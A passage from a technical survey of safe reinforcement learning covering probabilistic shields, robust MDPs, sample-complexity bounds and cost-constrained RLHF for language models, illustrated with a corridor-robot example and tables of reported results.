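Splitting a risk budget of 0.05 evenly over ten steps allows each step 0.005, which rules out every fast step. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that an even split is usually too conservative and describe a running budget, from which the shield subtracts only the immediate risk of each action. In the corridor, this produces the same numbers as the budget division above. However, it can allow too much risk when an action can lead to states with different risks. For example, if the budget is 0.05, a step might lead with equal probability to a state with an unavoidable failure probability of 0.1 or to one where the robot can avoid failure completely. The budget is still 0.05 in both states. If the robot uses all of it in the safer state, the total failure probability is 0.075, which exceeds the budget.

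The paper compares this shield with the 2025 budget shield on four tasks with known transition probabilities.

| Task and required safety | Recovery-based shield: return, safety | Budget shield: return, safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming, 0.96 | −21.4, 0.951 | −26.0, 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing, 0.95 | 1.00, 1.000 | 0.93, 0.978 |
| Colour bomb, 0.99 | 26.3, 0.997 | 19.0, 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man, 0.99 | 0.995, 0.997 | 0.966, 0.993 |

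The simpler shield led to a higher return every time, although only the budget shield preserves the optimum in theory. The algorithm still has to find that optimum, and a larger set of possible actions makes this harder. Each shield fell slightly short of the required safety once, by about the size of the reported uncertainty. In a wider comparison with ten runs per method, Goodall and Belardinelli found that their shield nearly always reached the required safety. PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were less consistent, and often earned less reward even when they were safe.

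### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies a shield to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. The designer supplies the options and rules that give the probability that a single action is safe. A learned critic estimates the probability that the whole option will finish safely, using the same product over time steps that defines the safety probability. This lets the shield account for later dangers without a model of the dynamics.

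The shield multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1, so it blocks an option outright only if its estimated safety is zero. Suppose the corridor robot can cross slowly, with safety 0.990, or fast, with safety 0.817, and crosses fast 90 percent of the time. The shield reduces this to 88 percent, and the robot's failure probability drops only from 0.166 to 0.162. The formula doesn't let the operator set a limit on the failure probability. The paper's theorem shows that the critic's equation has exactly one solution, but the theorem doesn't bound the shielded agent's failure probability.

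Reweighting works much better when some options are almost certain to be unsafe. Ascari and colleagues tested it in a simulated city where the agent had to avoid pedestrians and, on the larger of two maps, a military zone. The baseline was a Lagrangian version of PPO that used the same options.

| Map | Reduction in violations, critic trained beforehand | Reduction in violations, critic trained alongside the policy |
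|---|---|---|
| Large | Violations near zero | 83% |
| Small, with random repeats of the last action | 99% | 80% |

The shielded agents and the Lagrangian baseline all learned to reach the goal. On the small map, a shield that checked only the next action allowed far more violations, because a car that tries to turn just before it reaches a pedestrian may be forced to continue straight. The option shield reduced violations by a further 98 percent with a critic trained beforehand and by 75 percent with one trained alongside the policy. In all these tests, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise.

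## Unknown dynamics, changed conditions and adversaries

Even small errors in the transition probabilities can invalidate the guarantee of a certificate or a shield, because they add up over a trajectory.

### How model errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's distribution over next states is within ε of the true one. Then for any policy,

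|P_true(safe for T steps) − P_model(safe for T steps)| ≤ Tε.

To prove this, suppose the policy runs side by side in the model and in reality. While both copies are in the same state, they take the same action, and we link their random next states to agree as often as possible. The next states then differ with probability at most ε. By the union bound, the copies separate during the T steps with probability at most Tε. If they never separate, either both are safe or neither is, so the two safety probabilities differ by at most Tε.

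In the corridor, an ε of 0.005 over ten steps gives a bound of 0.05, which is the operator's whole allowance. The bound is almost exact in this case. If both fall probabilities are 0.005 higher than the model assumes, the always-slow robot falls on 5.8 percent of crossings instead of 1.0 percent, and no policy meets the limit. The robot with two fast steps falls on 9.4 percent instead of 4.7 percent. The bound guarantees that this robot stays within the limit only if ε is below about 0.00027.

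For continuous states, the bound can be far too pessimistic. In the two heated rooms, an error of 0.024 °C in one room's predicted temperature is a tenth of the random disturbance, but it shifts the distribution by 0.04 in total variation. Over 60 steps the bound is 2.4, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Total variation ignores the distance between states, so a next state that is off by 0.01 °C counts as much as one that is off by 10 °C.

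### Intervals and worst cases

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates each transition probability by sampling and puts an exact binomial interval around the estimate. If each of ψ intervals misses the true value with probability at most τ, all of them are correct with probability at least 1 − ψτ.

The corridor has two unknown fall probabilities, so each needs a 97.5 percent confidence interval to give 95 percent confidence overall. If the agent falls on 10 of 10,000 slow test steps and 200 of 10,000 fast ones, the interval is 0.0004 to 0.0020 for slow steps and 0.0170 to 0.0234 for fast steps.

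A robust MDP keeps the whole set of possible distributions and assumes the worst one. Formally, an imaginary adversary chooses a distribution from the set after each action. The lowest failure probability that the agent can then ensure is 1 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it satisfies

F(s) = min over actions a of max over permitted P of E_P[F(next state)].

With intervals, the maximum is easy to find by giving each next state its lower limit, then assigning the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits.

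The adversary chooses separately for every state and action, a property known as (s, a)-rectangularity. Dynamic programming requires this independence, but it can make the model too pessimistic. For example, a steady crosswind of unknown direction is modelled as a wind that can change direction at every step and always blow towards the nearest edge.

In the corridor, the worst case is the upper limit for each speed. The table shows the best return the robot can earn while its worst-case failure probability stays at or below 0.05, assuming that the observed fall rates equal the true ones.

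| Test steps at each speed | Upper limit, slow | Upper limit, fast | Worst-case failure, always slow | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0324 | 0.062 | No acceptable policy |
| 10,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0234 | 0.020 | 11.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0210 | 0.012 | 11.76 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0203 | 0.011 | 11.89 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.0010 | 0.0200 | 0.010 | 11.95 |

Collecting the data for the second row involved about 210 falls, which is acceptable in a simulator but probably not on a physical robot. A binomial test of the always-slow policy needs much less data but covers only that policy. Because the intervals cover every policy at once, the designer can try thousands of policies without correcting for picking the best.

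### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court's earlier budget shield requires known probabilities. The robust version gives the agent the same kind of failure budget, but the average next budget must not exceed the current one under any distribution in the probability intervals. With 10,000 test steps per speed, a fast first step uses 0.0234 and leaves a budget of 0.027, enough for nine slow steps. A second fast step would leave about 0.004, but the remaining eight slow steps need 0.016 in the worst case, so the shield blocks the second fast step.

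The shield also handles more general safety rules, provided that any violation shows up in finite time. In one test environment, an agent that steps on a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more step. A 22-state automaton tracks this rule, and combining it with the 225-cell grid gives a model with 4,950 states.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound. Every policy it permits keeps the failure probability within the limit, whatever the adversary does, and the agent always has at least one permitted choice. They also prove that the shield is close to optimal for the robust MDP. For every policy that is safe in the worst case, some permitted policy has a return lower by at most

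2B e / (e + m),

where B bounds the total return, e is the largest overestimate of F in any state, and m is the operator's limit minus the estimate of F at the start. If B is 20, e is 0.001 and m is 0.03, the loss is at most 1.3. If F is exact, there is no loss.

When the shield uses only a simplified state, this second theorem also requires the history of simplified states to determine the full history. In the paper's Pac-Man game, the simplified state omits the coins, but the condition holds because Pac-Man's past positions determine which coins are left. One of the paper's media-streaming tasks doesn't seem to meet the condition, because its simplified state omits a data buffer that changes at random. The safety theorem still applies to that task.

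The confidence level applies only to whether all the intervals contain the true probabilities. If they do, every permitted policy is safe in the real environment, both during and after training. If any interval doesn't, the theorem gives no guarantee. With a limit of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the overall probability that a crossing fails, counting the chance of misleading data, could therefore be as high as 0.0975.

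A large model needs many intervals, but each one widens only slowly as their number grows. If each of five actions could lead from any of the 225 cells to any cell, there are about 253,000 intervals. The upper limit for a transition that never occurred in the samples is then a little over four times the limit for a single interval at 95 percent confidence.

Transitions that never occurred are a bigger problem. After 10,000 samples without a particular transition, the upper limit on its probability is still 0.0016, so the adversary can send the agent from any cell straight to a bomb with that probability. Over 100 steps, the risk is about 0.15. The designer therefore has to know which transitions are possible, or assume that every possible transition has some minimum probability. With that assumption, enough samples can rule out a transition that never occurred.

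### How the reward recovers

A further theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy in the true environment. The proof follows that best policy for T steps and then switches to one that is as safe as possible in the learned model. By the side-by-side argument, the model error adds at most Tη to the failure probability, where η is the largest total variation distance between the true distribution and any distribution in the intervals. Another term, Δ, accounts for the difference between the lowest failure probabilities in the learned and true models. Mixing in a policy that is safer than required by a margin κ brings the total back within the limit. With discounting and an exact F, the loss of return is at most

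2Z/(1 − γ) × [γ^T + (Tη + Δ)/(κ + Tη + Δ)],

for any T, where Z bounds the reward per step. As the number of samples grows, η and Δ shrink to zero and the loss disappears. The rate is no use for planning, though. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 2 and a margin of 0.03, η would have to be below one in ten million to guarantee a loss of less than 1.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested robust shields on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs and Pac-Man, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every state and action. In some environments, no shield could meet the safety limit when there were too few samples, as in the first row of the corridor table. With more samples, the robust shields met the required safety level throughout, and their returns rose close to those of a shield given the exact probabilities. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over three training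 runs.

A shield built from point estimates, which ignore sampling error, often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety requirement at small and moderate sample sizes. In the corridor, for example, if 1,000 fast test steps happen to produce 15 falls and 1,000 slow ones produce none, such a shield allows three fast steps, and the robot's true fall rate is 6.5 percent of crossings.

The measured safety levels only weakly support the theorem. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and several tasks required a safety probability of only 0.5. For the task that required 0.99, a policy with a true safety probability of 0.95 would complete 45 episodes without a failure about 10 percent of the time.

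### Learning the model behind the shield

The robust shield needs samples of every state and action before training starts, which requires a simulator that can be set to any state. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that must start each run in the initial state and learn from its own runs. It knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the algorithm re-estimates the probability intervals and computes a new shield.

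The shield allows an action if, even in the worst case, the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. Before the first update, almost no action qualifies, so the agent depends on this fallback.

A cautious shield can also keep the agent from learning what would relax the shield, because an untried action has a wide interval and looks as bad as a dangerous one. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5 percent of steps and picks any action at random. When the researchers restricted these random steps to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments.

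While the model is being learned, this method doesn't bound the failure probability. The random steps bypass the shield, the fallback can permit actions above the limit, and the shield doesn't track risk already taken. The default intervals also have no guarantee for finite data. They converge to the true probabilities only if the agent visits every transition infinitely often.

Brorholt and colleagues also tested intervals that contain all the true probabilities with at least 90 percent confidence. These intervals use Hoeffding's inequality, which gives the same width for rare and common events. With 1,000 transitions to estimate, 10,000 visits to a state and action leave an uncertainty of ±0.022. For an event that never occurred in those visits, the upper end of an exact binomial interval would be about 0.001. This is probably part of why the Hoeffding intervals sometimes stayed too wide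 for the shield to find an action that met the limit.

The table shows the failure probability of the final policy for different update schedules, averaged over 100 runs. A model checker calculated these numbers from the true dynamics, so they don't depend on test episodes.

| Shield update | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 250 episodes | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
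| Every 1,000 episodes | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Every 2,000 episodes | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |

With updates every 1,000 episodes, four of the five average failure rates were below the shield's threshold of 5 percent. Unshielded agents failed in 40.1 percent of episodes at the crossroads, where they preferred a risky but rewarding road, and in 99.2 percent near the gravity well. In most environments, the adaptive shield led to about as many violations during training as a shield that used the true probabilities.

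The aircraft task, in which the agent must avoid another plane, exceeds the threshold on every schedule. The agent finds an imperfect route early and visits it often, so the intervals along it become narrow and the route looks safer than less explored ones. The shield then keeps the agent on it. A robust shield is therefore not always safer than an optimistic one when the agent's choices determine where the data come from.

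The results also depended on how many steps the shield looks ahead. Near the gravity well, the final policy failed in 47.1 percent of episodes with a lookahead of 6 steps, 4.0 percent with 100 and 1.5 percent with 200. Over the same range, the return fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### How much data a constraint costs

Researchers have also worked out how much data any algorithm needs to learn a good policy for an unknown CMDP. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) assumes a simulator that the learner can start in any state. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) requires the learner to collect its data in ordinary episodes. In both, the policy's return must be within ε of the best.

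| Data source | Cost may exceed the budget by ε | Cost must stay within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, discount factor γ | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) samples | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) samples |
| Episodes of H steps | SAH³ / ε² episodes | SAH⁵ / (ε²ζ²) episodes |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and the formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors. The Slater constant ζ is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the budget. If small violations are acceptable, learning with a constraint takes essentially no more data than learning without one. Lower bounds show that the formulas can't be improved in general, so the extra data needed for strict compliance is unavoidable.

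The ratio of H²/ζ² between the two columns comes from the safety margin a learner needs when it must not exceed the budget. Its cost estimates contain errors, so it has to aim for a budget lower by some margin Δ. It can meet this tighter budget by mixing the best policy with the safest one, giving the safest a weight of Δ/ζ. If each step's reward is at most 1, this loses at most HΔ/ζ of return. To keep the loss within ε, the margin must be no larger than εζ/H. The learner therefore has to estimate costs H/ζ times more precisely than if it were allowed to exceed the budget by ε. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes H²/ζ² times as much data.

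In the corridor, H is 10 and ζ is 0.04, so strict compliance multiplies the bound by 62,500. Lowering the operator's limit from 0.05 to 0.02 would reduce ζ to 0.01 and multiply the strict bound by another 16. These figures describe the hardest problems of a given size. The corridor is much easier because, with rewards scaled to at most 1 per step, tightening the budget loses about 24 units of reward per unit of budget, while the general argument allows for a loss of H/ζ, or 250.

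The dependence on ζ extends beyond short episodes and discounted costs to long-run averages, for which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a strict bound that also grows with 1/ζ².

"Strict" refers to the policy the algorithm returns after training. Liu and colleagues return a random mixture of all the policies from training so, as with other guarantees for averages, individual policies may exceed the budget. Their measure of violations during training also lets cautious episodes cancel out risky ones, even though a cautious episode cannot undo damage to a robot.

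### Different worst cases for reward and cost

A robust CMDP maximises the worst-case return while keeping the worst-case cost within its budget. In the corridor, the highest fall probabilities are the worst case for both return and cost, so the problem reduces to an ordinary CMDP and Lagrangian methods remain sound. In general, the worst case for return can differ from the worst case for cost.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a lift of unknown speed. If the lift is slow, the robot earns 6 and never falls. If it is fast, the robot earns 10 and falls with probability 0.08. The worst-case return is 6 and the worst-case failure probability is 0.08, but they occur at different lift speeds. With a penalty of 50 per fall, the penalised return is 6 for the slow lift and 10 − 4 = 6 for the fast one. An algorithm that looks for a single worst lift speed values taking the lift at 6, whereas the robust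 Lagrangian combines the separate worst cases and values it at 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot could instead take the stairs safely and earn 5.9, the first algorithm would prefer the lift, even though its failure probability could exceed a limit of 0.05.

In *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain why this also breaks the usual proof of zero duality gap. In an ordinary CMDP, the Lagrangian is the return for the reward r − λc in one environment, so it is linear in the occupation measure. In the robust problem, the Lagrangian adds values from different environments. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the occupation measures policies produce under their worst cases need not form a convex set, so the average of two may be one that no policy produces. The gap can then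 be positive, as in the interval example from *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies closes the gap if the agent remembers the result and some policy satisfies the constraints strictly. The mixture's worst-case return is at least the average of the two policies' worst-case returns, and its worst-case cost is at most the average of their worst-case costs, so the best return is again a concave function of the budget.

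The problem remains hard to solve even after the gap is closed. For a fixed λ, robust value iteration still can't find the best policy (*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, 2025). Policy gradient methods can also get stuck. Kitamura and colleagues construct an example with two environments, in which a change of action improves the objective in one and worsens the constraint in the other. The two gradients cancel at a policy whose Lagrangian is worse than the optimum by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.99 this is about 18.6, compared with a discounted total of 100 for a cost of 1 at every step.

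The proposed remedy follows the gradient of either the objective or the constraint at each update, not their sum. According to the original paper, this finds a near-optimal policy, but an erratum withdraws that claim because a step in the proof is false. The erratum also states that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty is independent for each state and action.

A positive duality gap removes the usual reason to trust a primal-dual algorithm, though it doesn't prove that every such algorithm will fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* works on the constrained problem directly, without a Lagrange multiplier, and has convergence guarantees under additional assumptions. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) does the same for long-run average costs, where strong duality can also fail.

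Robust shielding avoids much of this difficulty because it applies the worst case only to safety. The agent learns its reward from the environment it interacts with, so there is no separate worst case for reward to reconcile with the one for safety.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a duality gap can also appear when the constraint limits the highest cost along a trajectory instead of the total, even if some policy satisfies the constraint strictly. If the constraint is on the expected highest cost and the dynamics are known, adding the highest cost so far to the state solves the problem, as the failure flag did, because each increase in that maximum can then be treated as an ordinary one-step cost.

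### When conditions change

An interval from test data accounts for sampling error, but not for a floor that becomes wetter after the test. A designer who expects such changes can widen the intervals by judgement. If the fall probabilities might rise to 0.003 for a slow step and 0.03 for a fast one, the corridor robot may take a fast last step on only 78 percent of crossings. If the floor then stays dry, the robot's return is 10.68 instead of 11.95. The statistical confidence level no longer covers the whole claim, because part of the claim depends on the designer's estimate of how bad the floor can get.

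A robust MDP treats deliberate interference with the dynamics the same way as accidental changes. If someone wets the floor on purpose, the guarantee still holds as long as the fall probabilities stay within the model's intervals.

### False sensor readings

Someone who falsifies the robot's observations can make a safe policy unsafe without changing the dynamics. The robot with two fast steps goes fast once it has completed eight steps. If an attacker makes its step counter always read eight, it goes fast at every step and falls on 18.3 percent of crossings instead of 4.7 percent. Every interval in the model is still correct, but the certificate no longer applies because it depends on the robot going slow for the first eight steps.

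If the error in the readings is limited, the designer can check the policy against every reading that the attacker could produce. Suppose the counter can be wrong by at most one. An attacker can then make the robot start going fast one step early, which gives three fast steps and a failure probability of 0.065. If the designer programs the robot to go fast only when the counter reads nine, the attacker can cause at most two fast steps, and the failure probability is at most 0.0473. Without an attack, this robot takes one fast step and earns a return of 10.90, which is 0.91 less than with the original policy.

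For a neural network policy with continuous observations, the Lipschitz constants from certification can also bound the effect of observation errors. If a reading is off by at most τ, the certificate's expected value after the next step rises by at most L_V L_f L_π τ. With all three constants equal to 2 and τ = 0.01, this is 0.08, so the certificate remains valid if its expected decrease exceeds the required amount by at least 0.08. The method works only for small errors, and no useful τ covers an attacker who can replace an entire camera image.

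A budget shield would protect the corridor robot even from a counter that always reads eight. The risk of each step depends only on speed, so the shield would still block a third fast step. But if the risk depends on something the robot observes, such as a pedestrian ahead, a false reading can cause errors in both the policy and the shield. The shield then needs a separate sensor that the attacker can't reach.

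Ordinary testing doesn't reveal this weakness. Ninety crossings without a fall support a claim about crossings under the same conditions, but an attacker chooses different conditions. Training with random sensor errors can make a policy less sensitive to typical errors, but it gives no bound for the worst reading an attacker could choose.

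## Cost constraints in the training of language models

It is easy to see when the robot in the corridor has fallen, but the designer may not know how likely each step is to cause a fall. When a language model writes a single response, the dynamics are known exactly, and the hard part is deciding whether the response is harmful.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an MDP. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. The transition is deterministic because it only appends the chosen token to the text. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

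The state contains the whole text, including any harmful passage, so it needs no separate failure flag. A cost of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other would therefore work like the first-entry cost. Dynamic programming is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens.

The transition is known only while the language model generates all the text. When a user replies or a tool returns a result, the next state also depends on that reply or result.

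### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) noted in *Safe RLHF* that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict in such comparisons, since a refusal can be both the safest answer and the least useful. They therefore asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately on each criterion, and trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings.

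The crowdworkers also labelled each response as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm. These labels set the zero point of the cost. The cost model treats 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that a response with cost C is harmful, so a cost of 2 means a probability of 88 percent and a cost of −2 means 12 percent.

Dai and colleagues wanted C to be at most 0 for every response. They considered this too difficult for reinforcement learning and instead required the mean of C, plus an adjustable constant d, to be at most 0. This gives a CMDP, which they solved with the usual primal-dual updates, using a moving average of the cost to adjust λ.

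Dai and colleagues applied the procedure three times, starting with Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that drew harmful answers and added them to the training data. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. This drop reflects the whole procedure, including the new prompts and comparisons, and not the constraint alone. Dai and colleagues tested the adaptive multiplier separately against seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high penalties improved one objective but worsened the other, and penalties of 1 and 2 still gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier.

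Several later methods keep this formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that also take images as input. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) seeks a method that needs less computation than Safe RLHF, which has to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation.

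### A good average with harmful answers

When a constraint applies to the mean cost across prompts, a negative cost on one prompt can offset a positive cost on another. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets the constraint even though the second response is harmful.

Suppose that every harmless response costs −10 and every harmful one costs 5, and that the model always answers harmfully on a fraction q of prompts. The mean cost is

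5q − 10(1 − q),

which is at most 0 as long as q is at most 2/3. The constraint therefore allows the model to fail every time on two thirds of all prompts.

A stricter limit helps only while harmless and harmful responses keep roughly the same scores. With these scores, a limit of −9.25 restricts q to 5 percent. But if training makes the harmless responses score −20 instead of −10, the same limit allows q to reach 43 percent. The union bound doesn't have this problem, because it assumes that costs are never negative and that every failure has a cost of at least 1. But even if every cost were exactly 0 or 1, a limit on the average over starting states would still let a model fail every time on some prompts.

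Peng and colleagues measured both the mean cost and the share of safe responses. Their method, RePO, replaces C in the penalty with max(0, C), so harmless responses can no longer offset harmful ones.

| Starting model and training | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no further training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
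| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, instruction training only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's mean cost was well below the limit of 0, yet the cost model classified 23 percent of its responses as unsafe. RePO did better on both measures. The two safety columns use different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure the cost model's error. GPT-4's ratings are still a useful check, because the cost model that scored the RePO model was also used to train it.

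RePO's theorem concerns a policy that never produces a response with a positive cost C. An ordinary language model gives every token some probability, so it can't meet this condition exactly if any such response exists. When the condition isn't met, the mean of max(0, C) doesn't determine how often the model fails, just as the expected number of unsafe steps didn't determine how often a robot failed. RePO's penalty weight never decreases, like the multiplier in the robot tasks with a budget of zero, so Peng and colleagues cap it.

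### Constraints on the tail

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a test to Safe RLHF. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, uses held-out prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained model's mean cost. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. However, the bound applies only to the mean. If safe responses have a cost of −10 and unsafe ones a cost of 5, a model that always responds unsafely to half of the prompts has a mean cost of −2.5 and would pass given enough held-out prompts.

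Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, measure how much lower the new model's cost is at each rank, and require the average of these improvements to reach a chosen value, 10 in their experiments. Ranks where the cost has risen count as zero in this average. If every response from the reference model costs 0, a new model with costs of −20 on 90 percent of responses and 30 on the rest has an average improvement of 18, so it meets the requirement although its worst tenth of responses has become much worse.

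The method can also put all the weight on the worst responses, which corresponds to CVaR. In the experiments, the cost model classified 97 percent of this version's responses as safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF, 92 percent for the version with equal weights and 55 percent for the reference model. Despite having more responses classified as safe, the CVaR version had a higher mean cost than Safe RLHF. It was also less helpful.

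The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts that played no part in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6 percent of prompts and more harmful on 24.9 percent, and both figures varied by about 7 percentage points between training runs. The constraint also pools all prompts and measures improvement over a reference model, so it sets no absolute limit on the failure probability. (Another line of work, which *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes, maximises the average reward over the worst fraction of responses and has no separate cost constraint.)

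Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the proportion of examples on which fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety by more than a set amount. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. They measure the drop in the log-probability that the model gives to each of 5,000 examples of safe answers. At most 5 percent of the examples may have a drop of more than 0.1, a loss of about a tenth of the original probability.

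An indicator of whether the drop exceeds 0.1 has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the indicator. With their settings, the ramp equals ten times the drop, or zero if the probability has risen. The training constraint therefore limits the mean drop to 0.005, counting rises as zero. As with the union bound, this stricter limit on an average implies the original limit on the proportion of drops above 0.1.

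Entesari and Fazlyab choose each update much as safe gradient flow does. They report that their method consistently outperformed existing defences on three models, in tests where up to half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Their guarantee covers the probability of the listed safe answers, not how often the model produces harmful ones. It requires exact gradients, and they acknowledge that it can fail when gradients are estimated from small batches.

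### Errors in the measured rate

A constraint on the failure rate itself needs a cost between 0 and 1 whose mean matches that rate. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trains a small model that takes images and text, using another model's estimated probabilities of harm and refusal as the costs. Han sets a budget of 0.10 for harmful answers to harmful requests and another of 0.10 for refusals of harmless requests.

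The multiplier stops changing when the estimated rate equals the budget ε. If the estimate is too high by b on average, the true rate is then ε − b. With a budget of 0.10, a scorer that understates harm by 0.05 would let the true rate settle at 0.15. In Han's experiment, the scorer put the refusal rate at 0.18 when it was really 0.02, an error of 0.16. The true refusal rate would have had to be −0.06 to meet the same budget of 0.10, so the multiplier kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, even though the model already refused hardly any harmless requests.

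Han used a mapping based on labelled responses to correct the scores used for the penalty and the budget. Averaged over three runs, the share of harmful answers on held-out adversarial prompts was 8.9 percent without budgets, 7.6 percent with the uncorrected scores and 4.8 percent with the corrected ones. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4.0 percent on 100 held-out queries.

GRPO, a common training algorithm for language models, caused a separate problem. It compares several responses to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. On a harmful prompt, the reward here is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability of harm. The factor 1 + λ multiplies both the differences and the standard deviation, so it cancels and the multiplier λ has no effect. Han avoided this by standardising the reward and the cost separately before applying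 λ.

The same language model labelled the responses used for the correction and judged the final results, which could favour the corrected version. A correction based on another model's labels gave a similar result in a related set of runs, with 6.6 percent harmful answers instead of 6.1. The error in the harm scores also changed during training, so the correction had to use responses from different stages of a run.

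A developer can also enforce a limit after training. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) rejects some of a model's outputs during use to keep the expected risk within a limit, which can make an otherwise unsafe model acceptable. If the risk is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the expected risk is the probability of a harmful output.

### A cost budget for every response

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every response within a cost budget, not just the average. As in Sauté RL, they add the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and after a token with cost c it becomes

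z′ = (z − c)/γ.

Costs can't be negative, so an overspent budget never recovers. Once the remaining budget z reaches zero, the task cost becomes infinite. By the theorem, if an optimal policy has a finite expected cost, its responses stay within the budget with probability 1, because any positive probability of an infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite.

No policy could guarantee zero falls in the corridor because its transitions were random, but text generation has no random transitions. The finite-cost condition still matters, because the theorem gives no guarantee for a prompt if every available policy might give an over-budget response to it.

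The practical algorithm, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It samples several continuations at a time, estimates whether each will finish within the budget and at what task cost, and extends the best. It also replaces the infinite cost with a large number n. With n = 1,000, a 0.001 probability of exceeding the budget adds only 1 to the expected cost, so the best policy might still have that risk.

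The search also depends on what the underlying model tends to write. If only 1 percent of its responses to a prompt fit the budget, there is a 28 percent chance that none of 128 independent samples will fit. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04 percent of the responses stayed within the budget, so almost one in eleven exceeded it despite the theorem. With a model already trained with Safe RLHF, all of them stayed within it. If that result covers all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, it shows with 99 percent confidence that less than 0.14 percent of responses to similar prompts would exceed the budget.

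### A score within budget and a harmless answer

These percentages count responses whose total score, according to a cost model from Safe RLHF, is at most 10. They don't measure how many responses a person would consider harmless. By the union bound,

P(harm) ≤ P(score over budget) + P(harm and score within budget).

By Ji and colleagues' theorem, the first term on the right is zero. The second term depends on the cost model's errors, which the theorem doesn't cover.

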